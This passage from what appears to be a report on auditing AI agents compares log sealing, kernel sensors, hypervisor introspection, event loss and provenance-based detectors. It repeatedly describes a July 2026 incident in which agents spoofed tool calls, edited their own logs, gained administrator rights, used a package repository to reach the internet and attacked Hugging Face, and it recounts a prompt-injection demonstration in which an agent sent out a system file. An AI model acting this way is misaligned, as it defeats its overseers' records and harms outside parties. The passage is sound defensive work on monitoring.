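| WinSeal | A remote server stores entries, with optional sealing in the kernel | Usually 0.7–5 ms to reach the server | 9.5%, or 15% with sealing, compared with no logging |

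The percentages are not directly comparable because the researchers used different programs, computers and baselines. For example, the figure for CUSTOS, which looks the lowest, leaves out the overhead of the Linux Audit system it runs on.

The amount of activity matters even more. Mishra and Sekar found that KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 made programs take 6 to 10 times as long on average, even in their lightest tests. With eight processor cores in use, the overhead reached about 3,000%. They could reproduce the original papers' overhead of around 10% only with those papers' much lighter workloads. For instance, QuickLog2's test of the Redis database used a single client that generated 4,000 events per second, while Mishra and Sekar tried to match a rate of 300,000.

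The Nitro paper also found very high overheads for QuickLog2, and it shares an author, Viet Tung Hoang, with the QuickLog2 paper. Mishra and Sekar's criticism is therefore hard to dismiss as one team's choice of an unfair test, even though they were promoting a rival system.

Overloaded loggers also lose entries. In seven stress tests, QuickLog2 lost between 31% and 98% of its log data, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%. In the test that compiled the Linux kernel, which is similar to work that coding agents do, QuickLog2 lost 31% and Nitro lost none. According to Mishra and Sekar, a single lost record in earlier designs makes the later ones impossible to verify, so an overloaded computer can look like one with a tampered log. WinSeal avoids this by deriving each key from the entry's sequence number. Verification can then continue after a gap, although the gap alone does not show whether overload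 or an intruder caused it.

### What a seal cannot show

A valid seal proves that an entry has not changed since the logger sealed it, but not that the entry was true or that the logger recorded everything that happened. Schneier and Kelsey write that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker has gained control, and Ahmad and colleagues ignore such entries as untrustworthy. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client could insert garbage into their log, and that their proofs would then guarantee only that the garbage stays there unchanged.

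The spoofed tool calls of July 2026, for example, were false from the start. Even if OpenAI had sealed every entry immediately and sent a new Merkle root to an outside auditor each second, every proof would have been valid. A missing sequence number can reveal that somebody deleted a sealed entry, but not that an event never reached the logger, because such an event never gets a number. This is why sealing did not help the harness that kept a log about itself in the experiment that *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites.

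Seals can still help establish when an entry existed. In the previous section's invented job log, job 65 had a recorded time of 10:12, but its number suggested that it started after 10:21. If an outside auditor had received a root at 10:16 covering all the entries up to then, the investigator could have asked for proof that job 65 was among them. If no such proof existed, the entry must have been added later, but the investigator still wouldn't know whether somebody had falsified the time or the sandbox's clock was slow.

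### A proposed standard for agent logs

In March 2026, Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposed a standard log format for AI agents to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing in the IETF, and it was due to expire on September 29, 2026. Sharif intended it partly to help companies meet the record-keeping rules in the EU's AI Act. The format applies hash chains to tool calls, and other designs for agent logs could easily share its weak points.

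An audit trail in this format is a series of records that the agent itself writes. Each record contains a time, an identifier for the agent, the type of action, its outcome, and the SHA-256 hash of the previous record. A verifier recalculates the hashes and must report any mismatch as tampering. This catches careless edits, but the design requires only a plain hash chain without a secret. The draft acknowledges that a false record breaks the chain only if the attacker cannot also modify all the later records, and an agent that writes its own log may well be able to.

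The draft makes digital signatures optional. They would stop a storage company from rewriting records unnoticed, since the company does not have the signing key. But the key belongs to the agent, and the draft does not require a new key for each record, so anyone who obtains the key could sign a rewritten version of the whole session. If the agent's commands can read the key, the signatures do not protect against the agent.

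The draft's main defence against truncation is a closing record with a hash that covers the session. It recommends storing this hash in a separate, append-only system. That would protect strongly against changes made after the session ends, but the draft requires neither the closing record nor the separate storage. Both also come too late to reveal a change that the agent made earlier in the session. If a session ends without a closing record, the draft recommends that the monitoring system add one marked as crash recovery. That label is not evidence of a crash, because the monitoring system may have detected only that the session stopped.

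Privacy rules make the log harder to check against other evidence, because records must contain hashes of a tool's inputs and outputs instead of the text. An investigator with a process record could hash the command it shows and compare the two hashes, but they will match only if every character and the formatting are identical. Otherwise, the investigator needs the original text, which the draft allows but does not require operators to keep in a separate system.

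When an operator has to erase personal data, a "tombstone" replaces the record and keeps the old record's hash, so that validators can accept the break in the chain. The tombstone also includes a reason for the deletion, but it does not prove that the reason is true or that anybody approved the deletion. An investigator would need a separate record of the request.

Some of these problems have fairly simple fixes, such as having the harness produce and sign the records outside the sandbox and send the latest hash to another organization every few seconds. This would make the log much harder to rewrite, but the harness could still record "success" in the outcome field for a failed command if it received false output.

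### Write-once storage

Write-once storage accepts new data but does not let anyone change or delete it, at least for a set period. According to Schneier and Kelsey, only such hardware can stop someone from deleting entries on an untrusted machine, since cryptography can only reveal the deletion. Their examples include writable CDs and paper printouts.

Cloud companies now offer the same protection as a service. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends it, through Amazon's Object Lock feature, for agent logs that a company needs for compliance. A cloud service avoids a problem that Ahmad and colleagues identify with write-once drives attached to the monitored computer. An administrator who reads such a drive remotely has to go through an operating system that may be compromised, and so cannot be sure that the data came from the drive.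 The drives also need replacing when they are full.

The service protects an entry only after receiving it. If a harness uploads its transcript at the end of a session, an agent with access to the local copy can edit it at any time during the session, and the service will preserve the edited version. Uploading each entry as it occurs reduces this risk. Sealing entries while they await upload would reveal changes made during that time, provided the agent cannot access the key.

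AWS also advises companies to remove personal information before storing logs, because it is difficult to remove later. This is sensible for privacy, but a filter that removes part of a command by mistake leaves the stored entry incomplete from the start. An investigator could then take the gap for an attempt to hide something. A record of what the filter removed, and under which rule, would help investigators tell a filtering error from deliberate concealment.

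## Recording an agent from outside its sandbox

Where the recording takes place largely determines whether an investigator can find the false and missing entries that a seal cannot reveal. The table compares five recording points, ordered from closest to the agent's commands to farthest away.

| Recording point | What it captures | What it cannot interpret | What an agent would have to compromise to falsify it | Main cost |
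|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel sensor | Program starts, file access, connections | The purpose of an action, and usually the data written | The kernel that runs the sensor | Slower programs or lost events |
| Hypervisor | A virtual machine's memory, processor state and devices | The meaning of the bytes, without a description of the guest's operating system | The hypervisor, or the kernel structures that the monitor reads | Engineering work, and delays if it intercepts frequent events |
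| Harness | Tool calls and the text they return | Anything a command did beyond that text | The harness, or only the program that returns the text | Upkeep as the agent software changes |
| Model server | Prompts, replies and any reasoning the provider keeps | Whether the reasoning is honest and what the commands did | The provider's systems, or the tool results sent to the model | Storage and loss of privacy |
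| Network | Destinations, times and amounts of data | Encrypted content, and which program sent it | The proxy or firewall, or a service it trusts | Decryption, if the operator wants the content |

### Kernel sensors

Many newer kernel sensors use eBPF, a Linux feature that lets administrators attach small programs to points in the kernel, such as the start of a system call. Before running each program, Linux checks that it will finish and access memory safely, so a faulty sensor should not crash the machine. *eAudit*, by Sekar, Kimm and Aich, uses eBPF to record 80 types of system call without changing the kernel's code.

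These records are detailed but hard to interpret. eAudit stores the arguments of each system call except the data a program reads or writes, so it could show that an agent's script wrote to a results file but not which results it wrote. Attributing events to the right container can also be difficult. *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* argues that audit systems on the host often miss details of what containers do, and proposes an eBPF extension that audits each container separately. Sekar and colleagues object that this extension requires a modified kernel, which operators are reluctant to run on important machines.

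A sensor that runs in a kernel is also only as secure as that kernel. OpenAI reports that during the July 2026 incident, two agents independently gained administrator rights on July 9 in the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. Those rights might have let them interfere with any sensor in that machine's kernel. A record made by the hypervisor would have been harder for them to reach.

### Reading a virtual machine from the hypervisor

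In *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, Garfinkel and Rosenblum note that a monitor inside a computer can observe almost everything there but is exposed to intruders, while one on the network is safer but can observe only traffic. They propose virtual machine introspection, which reads a virtual machine's memory, registers and devices from the hypervisor, which software inside the virtual machine normally cannot access.

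The hypervisor can read the guest operating system's memory only as pages, not as programs or files. To check whether somebody has altered a running login server, a monitor must work out where the server's code is in memory and which parts the guest has moved to disk. Garfinkel and Rosenblum's prototype, Livewire, does this with a library that uses debugging information from the guest's kernel to determine, for example, which processes are running. Each guest operating system needs a matching library.

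If an intruder changes the guest's kernel so that it no longer matches this description, the library may return a wrong result. Livewire blocks changes to some important parts of kernel memory, but the researchers acknowledge that many others are unprotected. Introspection therefore protects the monitor better than the accuracy of what it reads.

Even a correct reading of memory can mislead. One of Livewire's checks searched all of memory for text typical of known attack tools. Searching for "adore", the name of a rootkit, had worked well in selected files but caused false alarms in memory, where the word could appear for many other reasons. The check also found attack tools before anyone had run them, for instance while they were still downloading. Similarly, a command found in an agent's memory may come from a manual the agent read, so its presence in memory is weak evidence that it ran.

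Livewire's checks that waited for a specific event, such as a write to protected memory, did not measurably slow the machine while it unpacked the Linux source code. The researchers warn that intercepting every system call could be much slower.

### Replaying the whole machine

Introspection shows a machine's state while it runs, while deterministic replay can reproduce everything the machine did. ReVirt, which Garfinkel and Rosenblum cite as a system for secure logging and replay, starts with a copy of the virtual machine's disk. Most instructions give the same result whenever they run on the same data, so ReVirt records only what might differ between runs, which is data from outside the machine, such as network packets, and the exact instruction at which each interrupt arrived. Supplying the same data and interrupts at the same points reproduces the run instruction by instruction, even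 if an intruder had replaced the guest's kernel.

Replay could help investigate a spoofed tool call, because an investigator could stop it just before the result appeared and examine the program that produced the result. The harness's commands or the model's replies arrive from outside the virtual machine, so they would already be in the log, and nobody would have to run the model again. ReVirt also skips idle time during replay, and agents' sandboxes are often idle while the model generates text.

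Logging slowed ReVirt's test programs by at most 8%, and a day of ordinary desktop use produced 0.2 GB of logs. But these figures date from 2002 and apply to a machine with one processor. When several processor cores share memory, the order in which they access it can change the result, so a replay system has to record that order too. ReVirt does not record it, and an agent's sandbox may well have several cores.

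### The harness, the model server and the network

A harness records each tool call and its result as text, so an investigator does not have to infer them from system calls. Its main weakness is that it depends on the sandbox for the result, which the spoofed tool calls exploited. It also cannot directly observe the other programs that a command started.

The model server, the computer that runs the model, receives every prompt and produces every reply. Its copy of these messages can show which command the model requested, even if somebody later edits the harness's transcript, but not whether that command ran. The server may also hold the full reasoning that some providers summarize for customers, but Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) warn in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* that a compromised agent may deliberately record misleading reasoning to hide its intentions.

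A company that rents access to a model usually has to ask the provider for the server's records. If it runs the model itself, it controls the server but also has to prevent the agent from accessing it. In either case, full prompts are the most informative record, but they are also among the most sensitive because they can contain passwords, private files and customers' data.

Network logs are independent of what an agent writes in its transcript, but they can be just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's sandboxes were supposed to get software packages from an internal repository instead of contacting public websites. In July, agents used that repository to reach the internet. A log between the sandbox and the repository would have shown connections to an approved service, which could easily look routine. Seeing where the traffic went required another log between the repository and the internet.

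### Linking a model's request to its effects

Records from different points are most useful when investigators can tell which request led to which action. If a web page tricks an agent into adding a backdoor to a program, the harness may record only that a script ran successfully, and a kernel sensor may record only that a shell wrote to a file. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines the model's messages with kernel events to link requests to actions.

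AgentSight uses eBPF to record both an agent's messages to and from its model and its actions on the system. One set of probes attaches to encryption libraries, such as OpenSSL, and reads outgoing messages before they are encrypted and incoming ones after they are decrypted. Another set records when processes start, open files and make network connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants, which greatly reduces the volume of data.

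The tool then links the two streams in three ways:

- Process lineage follows each new process back to its parent, so a compiler started by a script is still connected to the agent.
- Timing links a reply from the model to events that follow within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Argument matching looks for file names, web addresses and commands from the reply in the arguments of later system calls.

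These signals together do not prove cause and effect, although Zheng and colleagues write that they "definitively establish" it. Two things can happen within half a second by coincidence, and a job that the model schedules for later falls outside the window. Lineage and matching arguments make a link much more convincing, but the researchers did not measure how often the tool makes false links or misses true ones.

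The AgentSight paper measures how much the tool slows an agent down by running Claude Code on a repository of programming tutorials, three times with AgentSight and three times without.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

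The average slowdown is 2.9%, so the paper's claim of less than 3% holds for the average but not for every task. The difference in the code-writing test is 1.1 seconds, and a model's response time can easily vary by that much between runs. Three runs are too few to separate the slowdown from this variation, but the slowdown is probably small.

The researchers also hid an instruction on a web page. While building a program, an agent followed the instruction and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. A second language model analyzed the merged record and flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's task. This single successful demonstration does not establish a detection rate.

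In these tests, Claude Code and its commands ran on the same server. When the harness runs outside the sandbox, probes inside cannot read its messages to the model, and the commands may not descend from its process. An operator would then need sensors in both places and another way to link messages to commands, such as attaching the tool call's identifier to the processes it starts. AgentSight also cannot recover reasoning that the provider keeps on the model server.

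### Events lost under load

A sensor in the right place can still fail to record an event. The audit system holds events in a memory buffer until a program called the collector removes them. If programs generate events faster than the collector can process them, the buffer fills up, and the system must either discard events or slow the programs down.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, studied what happens when one program generates a very large number of events. The program needs no administrator rights and may just be a busy web server. Because all programs share the collector, one program's activity can cause another's records to be lost. Sekar and colleagues tested audit systems with programs that create files, start other programs or compile software. The table shows the losses in both studies.

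| System | Jiang and colleagues | Sekar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linux Audit | Nearly all events | None, but programs ran 5–8 times slower |
| Sysdig | 31–33% on one core, 98.5–98.9% on 32 | Almost none when compiling Linux, over 95% in the worst test |
| LTTng | None on one core, about 60–72% on 32 | Not tested |
| CamFlow | Not tested in its original form | About 66% in a file test |
| PROVBPF | Not tested | About 98% in a file test |
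| NoDrop | None | Not tested |
| eAudit | Not tested | None |

The results for Linux Audit seem to conflict, which may be because of differences in its settings. Depending on those settings, when its queue is full, Linux Audit either makes programs wait or lets them continue and discards events. An investigator needs to know which behavior the settings allow before treating a missing entry as evidence.

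The Linux compilation test is somewhat reassuring for recording an agent that compiles programs. Compiling Linux uses a lot of processor time but makes relatively few system calls, and Sysdig kept up with it. Two other eBPF tools, Tracee and Tetragon, still lost a significant share of events. Sekar and colleagues note that the developers may not have intended these tools to record every system call.

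Jiang and colleagues also tested whether heavy activity in one web application could hide a break-in at another on the same server. They counted a trial as a failure if the audit system recorded nothing about the intruder's connection. With ordinary Linux settings, Sysdig and Linux Audit failed in all 120 trials, and LTTng failed in 107. Giving the two applications separate processor limits barely helped, because they still shared a collector. Gandhi and colleagues found that audit systems meant to withstand an attacker who controls the operating system generated no entries for the vast majority of attack events.

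### How NoDrop and eAudit reduce the losses

NoDrop, built by Jiang and colleagues, gives each thread (a sequence of instructions within a program) its own buffer. When the buffer is full, the thread processes its records before continuing its normal work. A program that generates millions of events therefore slows itself down without filling another program's buffer. In the break-in tests, NoDrop recorded the intruder's connection in all 120 trials under both arrangements.

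On average, applications had 6.58% more overhead with NoDrop than on ordinary Linux and 6.30% less than with Sysdig. NoDrop's overhead was below 2% for most programs that mainly use the processor, but between 19% and 31% in four reported tests of Postmark, which simulates a mail server's file activity. Jiang and colleagues assume that the kernel sensor and the stored records are secure, so the perfect score covers overload but not tampering.

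Sekar and colleagues instead make each record cheaper to handle. An eAudit record averages 17 bytes, compared with 175 for Sysdig and 850 for Linux Audit. Each processor core collects records in its own small buffer and passes them in batches to a larger shared one. Let *t*(q) be the time needed to pass on a batch and *t*(s) the time needed to wake the program that stores the records. If a batch contains *p* records and the program wakes after every *w* batches, the buffering cost per record is

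*O* = (*t*(q) + *t*(s)/*w*) / *p*

On the researchers' 12-core computer, *t*(q) was about 0.8 microseconds and *t*(s) about 2.9, so passing on every record separately would take 3.7 microseconds per record. With eAudit's default settings of 100 records per batch and 8 batches per wake-up, the time falls to about 0.01 microseconds per record. In some tests, eAudit lost up to 60% of events without batching, but it lost none with at least 18 records per batch.

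Larger batches have a drawback, because they leave more unprotected records in memory. With *N* cores, the maximum number waiting is approximately

*L* = (*N* + *w*) × *p*

or 2,000 records for 12 cores. eAudit reduces the risk by giving important events priority. By default, it passes on program starts and changes of privilege immediately, while ordinary reads and writes can wait. In tests that used all 12 cores, an average of 1,007 records were waiting, including 2.5 in the most critical group, compared with 188,000 for Sysdig.

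Sekar and colleagues estimate from the number of waiting records that eAudit needs at least 1 millisecond to clear them. Mishra and Sekar later measured far longer delays, especially on an idle machine. The tests wrote records to a local file, so they do not show how eAudit would perform when sending them all to another computer.

eAudit recorded about 17 million system calls per second without loss, and across all the tests it made programs take about 18% longer on average. Leaving out three programs designed to make as many system calls as possible reduces this to 5.8%. The researchers caution that machines with more than a dozen cores may need further changes. NoDrop's design gives a stronger reason to expect no loss at any load, because a thread cannot continue until it has emptied its full buffer.

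### An alarm for missing events

In an ordinary log, an event that the collector dropped looks the same as one that somebody deleted or that never happened. A detector that searches for suspicious entries finds nothing in any of these cases. Sensors therefore need to report when they drop events, and operators need an alarm that does not depend on the content of the remaining entries.

Some tools already warn operators that a log may be incomplete. *go-audit*, an alternative collector for Linux Audit events, reports "no buffer space available" when it cannot receive events quickly enough, but this message does not identify the missing events. Numbering events in the kernel, before they enter a buffer that can overflow, would also show how many are missing and roughly when they were lost.

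When events are lost can matter more than how many are lost. Suppose an hour-long session generates 10 million events, 1 million of them during a one-minute build. If the collector loses 95% of the events in that minute and no others, it loses only 9.5% of the session's events. But if the losses within that minute are random, a command that runs during the build has only a 5% chance of appearing in the log.

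A sensor that has crashed cannot report an error, but another machine can detect the crash by checking for a regular signal from the sensor and raising an alarm when the signal stops. A sensor may still send the signal on time while losing most of its data. Operators can test for this by running a program that makes a known number of system calls and counting how many appear in the log, which is how Sekar and colleagues measured losses.

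Pausing the agent can prevent further loss. Livewire can suspend a virtual machine when the monitor falls behind and resume it once the monitor catches up. A harness could similarly wait until the sensor has stored the events from one tool call before sending the next. This would slow the agent, though perhaps not by much, since it often waits several seconds for the model anyway.

### Isolated trace storage

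Complete records still need to be stored where the agent cannot edit them. The design that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 stores them in an isolated, append-only logging environment. The agents' environment can send it new events, but the agents cannot read or change events already stored there. The log records, in chronological order, the agent's operations and their outcomes, its reasoning and plans, and its exchanges with outside resources.

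This storage would prevent edits like those agents made to log files in their containers in July, but it would not prevent spoofed tool calls. The researchers recognize that an agent may try to leave a "clean-looking trace" from the start.

They did not test the protection itself. Their threat model assumes that attackers cannot delete or alter recorded events or falsify their origin. Most of the evaluation also used other researchers' published recordings. The results can therefore show how well a monitor works with reliable records, but not how reliable the storage would make those records.

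Those recordings identify each browser click by the number of an item on the page, without the text of the button or link, and storing them securely cannot restore that text. In two runs, the monitor's initial filter skipped a click that a full review had flagged as part of harmful behavior.

### What OpenAI changed after July

In its post-incident plan, OpenAI requires high-risk or untrusted code from models to run in virtual-machine sandboxes. The sandbox and the wider cluster have separate network controls, and other controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. If these barriers are independent, an agent that takes over its sandbox will still have to break through the others to reach the internet.

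OpenAI is also adding sensors on the host computers to detect unusual activity and attempts to gain higher privileges. It is adding traps that alert staff when an agent touches them, and automated tests of whether the controls still work. These tests could help expose a sensor that has stopped recording, but OpenAI does not describe them in enough detail to show whether they cover lost events. OpenAI also does not say where the sensors store their records or how much data they lose under load.

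Better sensors alone might not have stopped the July incident. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network for services they could connect to. Staff investigated and linked the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, heavy agent activity made the shared repository unavailable, and the resulting alert led staff to discover that agents had taken it over. Tests resumed on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

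OpenAI has therefore also changed how it responds to alerts. It is expanding automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. The most serious alerts notify staff at any hour, and teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but those agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. Agents that concealed their plans would be harder to detect, and records from the hosts and the network would then matter more.

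## Telling real activity from noise and decoys

Even a complete and accurate log can be full of irrelevant entries. These may come from ordinary work, an agent's mistakes, or decoys, which are actions taken only to distract whoever reads the log.

### How irrelevant activity misleads

*NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated attack in which an employee stole a company's app designs and deliberately set off false alerts to gain time. Only one of the four alerts concerned the theft. An analyst who checked them one at a time could have spent about 1.6 hours on the false ones, and the designs might have been online by then.

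Even without decoys, the number of alerts can exhaust the people who review them, a problem security staff call alert fatigue. Hassan and colleagues cite a study by the security company FireEye in which most organizations received 17,000 alerts a week. More than 51% of the alerts were false, and staff properly investigated only 4%. When intruders stole 40 million card records from the retailer Target in 2013, its staff had received many alerts but took them for false alarms because similar alerts were common.

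Irrelevant activity can also change what a detector treats as normal. Many detectors learn from past records, so anything that happens often enough in those records becomes part of the baseline. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on records from the customers of two security services. In one case, an intruder had taken over a computer before anyone installed a detector, so the training records included the intruder's activity. Four of the detectors then found at most a quarter of the malicious items. Training on clean records from another machine helped some of them find more, but their false alarms rose about as much, so the intruder's activity in the training records was probably not the only problem.

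### Noise that agents make by accident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face left a lot of noise, apparently unintended. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists hallucinated log entries and repeated actions among the signs of an AI-driven attack. According to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, the agents often followed skilled moves with malformed, pointless commands and left thousands of lines of incoherent text in the activity logs. Agents also repeated actions that had already succeeded, probably because parallel copies lost track of one another's work.

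Some of this noise was harmless code from a security exercise, which the agents had scattered around the network and which closely resembled real rootkits. When responders couldn't tell the difference, they rebuilt the system. This was one reason rebuilding about a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure took longer than expected. One of the post-mortem's co-authors, writing for the training organization SANS, argues that rebuilding "beats reconstructing a possibly hallucinated attack path". Rebuilding is a sensible way to restore a service, but it doesn't establish what the agents did.

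The Cloud Security Alliance recommends discarding malformed commands as routine agent noise and paying closer attention to hallucinated output, which in this case pointed to faults in the harness or the model's operation. Discarding all malformed commands is risky because a later agent or intruder could hide activity among them. A safer rule would be to discard a malformed command only when the process record shows that it started nothing of consequence. iTnews adds that the post-mortem's observations may not hold for future attacks, as models improve or experienced people direct them.

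### Predicting the next event

Anomaly detection is used to find activity that nobody has described in advance. A program learns what normal records look like and flags whatever differs from them. The simplest version treats the log as a sequence. DeepLog predicts each entry from the ones before it, while LogBERT hides some entries and predicts them from those on either side.

Suppose a model has learned from a coding agent's past sessions what the agent usually does after a test fails. The agent edits the program with probability 0.6, runs the test again with probability 0.3, and changes the test with probability 0.001. A common measure of surprise is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of the event. The three events score about 0.7, 1.7 and 10 bits, so a threshold of 8 bits would flag only the change to the test. That change may still be innocent, since the agent may be correcting an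 error in the test.

*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis et al., 2026) points out that sequence models like these do not explicitly represent which event depended on which. If a thousand unrelated entries separate a download from the program that uses it, the download may fall outside the stretch of log the model considers. Several agents working in parallel can cause the same problem without any decoys, because their entries are interleaved in the log.

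### Tracing causes through a provenance graph

A provenance graph records how processes, files and network connections interact. Each of these is a node, and each system call between two of them is an edge with a direction and a time. If a script reads a data file and writes a report, the graph has an edge from the file to the script and another from the script to the report.

The builder also has to decide when two entries refer to the same thing. In one of Xiao and colleagues' datasets, the graph had 24,623 nodes when each combination of network address and port was a separate node, but 4,463 when ports were ignored. Changing how nodes were identified raised one detector's AUC from 0.53 to 0.81. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random malicious item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

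Backward tracing starts from a known effect and follows the edges to everything that could have contributed to it. Suppose an agent's report contains a score that nobody can reproduce. The trace leads from the report to the script that wrote it, the two data files the script read, and the processes that created those files. If the agent also listed 3,000 directories and downloaded 200 manual pages in separate processes that wrote to none of these files, the trace leaves that activity out. It also leaves out anything that happened after the script wrote the report.

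Forward tracing follows an event's consequences in the same way. Hassan and colleagues describe two similar-looking alerts, each about a program that had made an unusual connection to another computer. Backward tracing led from one program to a malicious website and from the other to the company's own software repository. Forward tracing showed that the malicious program led to files being encrypted.

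Long-running programs make tracing much less selective. If a browser has contacted 500 websites and then saves a file, the graph doesn't show which site the file came from, so a tracing tool has to treat all 500 as possible sources. Researchers call this dependency explosion. An agent's harness poses the same problem because every command descends from it and every result returns to it. A backward trace that reaches the harness may therefore include nearly the whole session, along with any decoys.

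Some earlier systems divide a long-running program's activity into smaller units, but Hassan and colleagues object that this often requires changing the program's source code, which companies may not have. Dividing an agent's activity should be easier because the harness already gives each tool call an identifier. But the result of one call can still influence the next through the model, and system calls do not record that influence.

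### Scoring what remains

NoDoze, the system that Hassan and colleagues built, ranks existing alerts by how rare the surrounding events are. For each event, it calculates

*p* = *N*(source, action, destination) / *N*(source, action, any destination)

where *N* is the number of times that the event has happened across the organization. Suppose a text editor has started other programs 400 times, including a compiler 300 times and a file-transfer tool once. Starting the compiler has a probability of 0.75 and starting the file-transfer tool 0.0025. NoDoze combines these values along the paths before and after an alert, so a chain of rare events ranks above a single oddity among common ones.

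Newer detectors use neural networks to score nodes directly. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) describes two of them, Orthrus and Velox. Both convert file paths, commands and network addresses into numbers and predict the type of system call between two nodes. If the prediction is poor, the edge between those nodes gets a high anomaly score. Orthrus also considers each node's neighbors and recent history, while Velox looks only at the two nodes.

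Both set the alarm threshold at the highest score in a set of normal records kept for validation. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, show that this makes the false-alarm rate depend on the size of that set. If normal scores come from the same distribution before and after deployment, a new harmless node is as likely as any of the validation nodes to have the highest score. The expected number of false alarms is therefore

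*N*(test) / (*N*(validation) + 1)

Testing 100,000 harmless nodes produces about 10 false positives with 9,999 validation nodes and about 100 with 999. In one of Moon and colleagues' tests, using only part of a day's validation data raised the median number of false positives from 2 to 464, although the detector and its scores had not changed.

### What triage achieved at NEC Labs

Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze on five days of records from 191 computers at NEC Labs America, about a billion events. A commercial detector had produced 364 alerts, of which 50 came from simulated attacks and 314 were false. At a threshold that kept all 50 true alerts, NoDoze also kept 16% of the false ones, or about 50. This raised the share of alerts that were true from 14% to about half. The researchers estimate that it saved analysts about 90 hours, assuming each false alert takes 20 minutes to investigate.

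NoDoze also made the alerts easier to investigate. For a simulated ransomware attack, it reduced the graph from 5,948 nodes to 19. In nine of ten cases examined in detail, it kept every process relationship that mattered, but it lost 12% of them in the other. In the design-theft case, it ranked the real alert above all the deliberate false ones, because the thief's file transfer was new to the organization and the decoys used common programs. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single case, and decoys made of unusual events would be a harder test.

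The 84% reduction is probably optimistic, because it applies to a threshold that kept every true alert in this particular set, and an operator has to choose a threshold before knowing which alerts are true. Speed is another obstacle. NoDoze handled 95% of alerts in under 200 seconds each, including the time to build the graph. Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) note in *Carbon Filter* that provenance tools can take over a minute per alert, while there may be tens of millions of alerts a day. At one minute each, ten million alerts would take a single machine 19 years.

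### Re-evaluations of graph detectors

Many papers on graph detectors report nearly perfect results. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (2025), Bilot, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt eight of these systems in one framework and concluded that they were "not viable for practical deployment". A simple neural network, Velox, matched or beat the more complex systems on five of seven DARPA datasets. *On the Reproducibility of Provenance-based Intrusion Detection that uses Deep Learning* describes how missing data and incomplete or broken code hindered an attempt to reproduce eight such systems.

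Much of the apparent accuracy came from how researchers counted malicious nodes and correct detections. Some studies had labeled thousands of nodes as malicious, including every node within two steps of an attack. When Bilot, Pasquier and colleagues checked the DARPA records by hand, they found between 41 and 123 malicious nodes per dataset. Moon and colleagues examined 994 alarms from the detector ThreaTrace. The reported precision was 0.938 because the scoring rule gave credit for attack nodes near an alarm. Only seven of the alarms were on ThreaTrace's list of attack nodes, for a precision of 0.007.

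Using the test data's attack labels to choose a model or threshold also inflates results, since nobody has those labels in real use. Moon and colleagues found this practice in the released code of Orthrus, Velox, ThreaTrace and MAGIC.

Guerra and colleagues avoided it by choosing models and thresholds before the final test. They compared four learned detectors with an allowlist that flags any process whose program name or path did not appear in the training records. The table shows the allowlist beside the learned detector with the highest F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most attack processes and raises few false alarms.

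| DARPA dataset | Allowlist: precision | Allowlist: F1 | Allowlist: false-positive rate | Best learned detector: precision | Best learned detector: F1 | Best learned detector: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.429 | 0.021 | 0.12% | 0.883 (Velox) | 0.007 | 0.01% |
| FiveDirections | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.14% | 0 (all four) | 0 | 0–0.01% |
| Trace | 0.057 | 0.107 | 0.03% | 0.067 (Theseus) | 0.008 | Below 0.01% |
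| Theia | 0.177 | 0.273 | 0.24% | 0.605 (Theseus) | 0.251 | 0.01% |

The allowlist had the highest F1 on every dataset, although all the scores were low. On Cadets, most of Velox's alarms were correct, but it found fewer than 1% of the attack processes. That might be enough to start an investigation but not to show what happened. Theseus, the researchers' own model, did much better on Theia, which has the most complete file and command names. A lower threshold would have raised its F1 there to 0.62, well above the allowlist's.

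These datasets may also be easier than real work. Bilot and Pasquier cite criticism that the normal activity in them is artificial and the attacks are too conspicuous. Xiao and colleagues tried five detectors without changing their settings, first on two isolated test machines and then on a real attack in which intruders used cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. Each cell gives the share of malicious items the detector found, followed by the share of harmless items it flagged.

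| Detector | Windows test machine | Linux test machine | Real mining attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 73% / 45% | 33% / 19% | 39% / 51% |
| Flash | 26% / 4.8% | 0.2% / 2.7% | 0.3% / 4.3% |
| Orthrus | 2.3% / 0.01% | 0.4% / 1.0% | 0.03% / below 0.01% |
| Kairos | 95% / 12% | 27% / 51% | 1.6% / 52% |
| Nodlink | 81% / 36% | 1.8% / 2.7% | 86% / 18.5% |

On Windows, Kairos detected 42 of 44 malicious nodes but also flagged 2,821 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms were correct.

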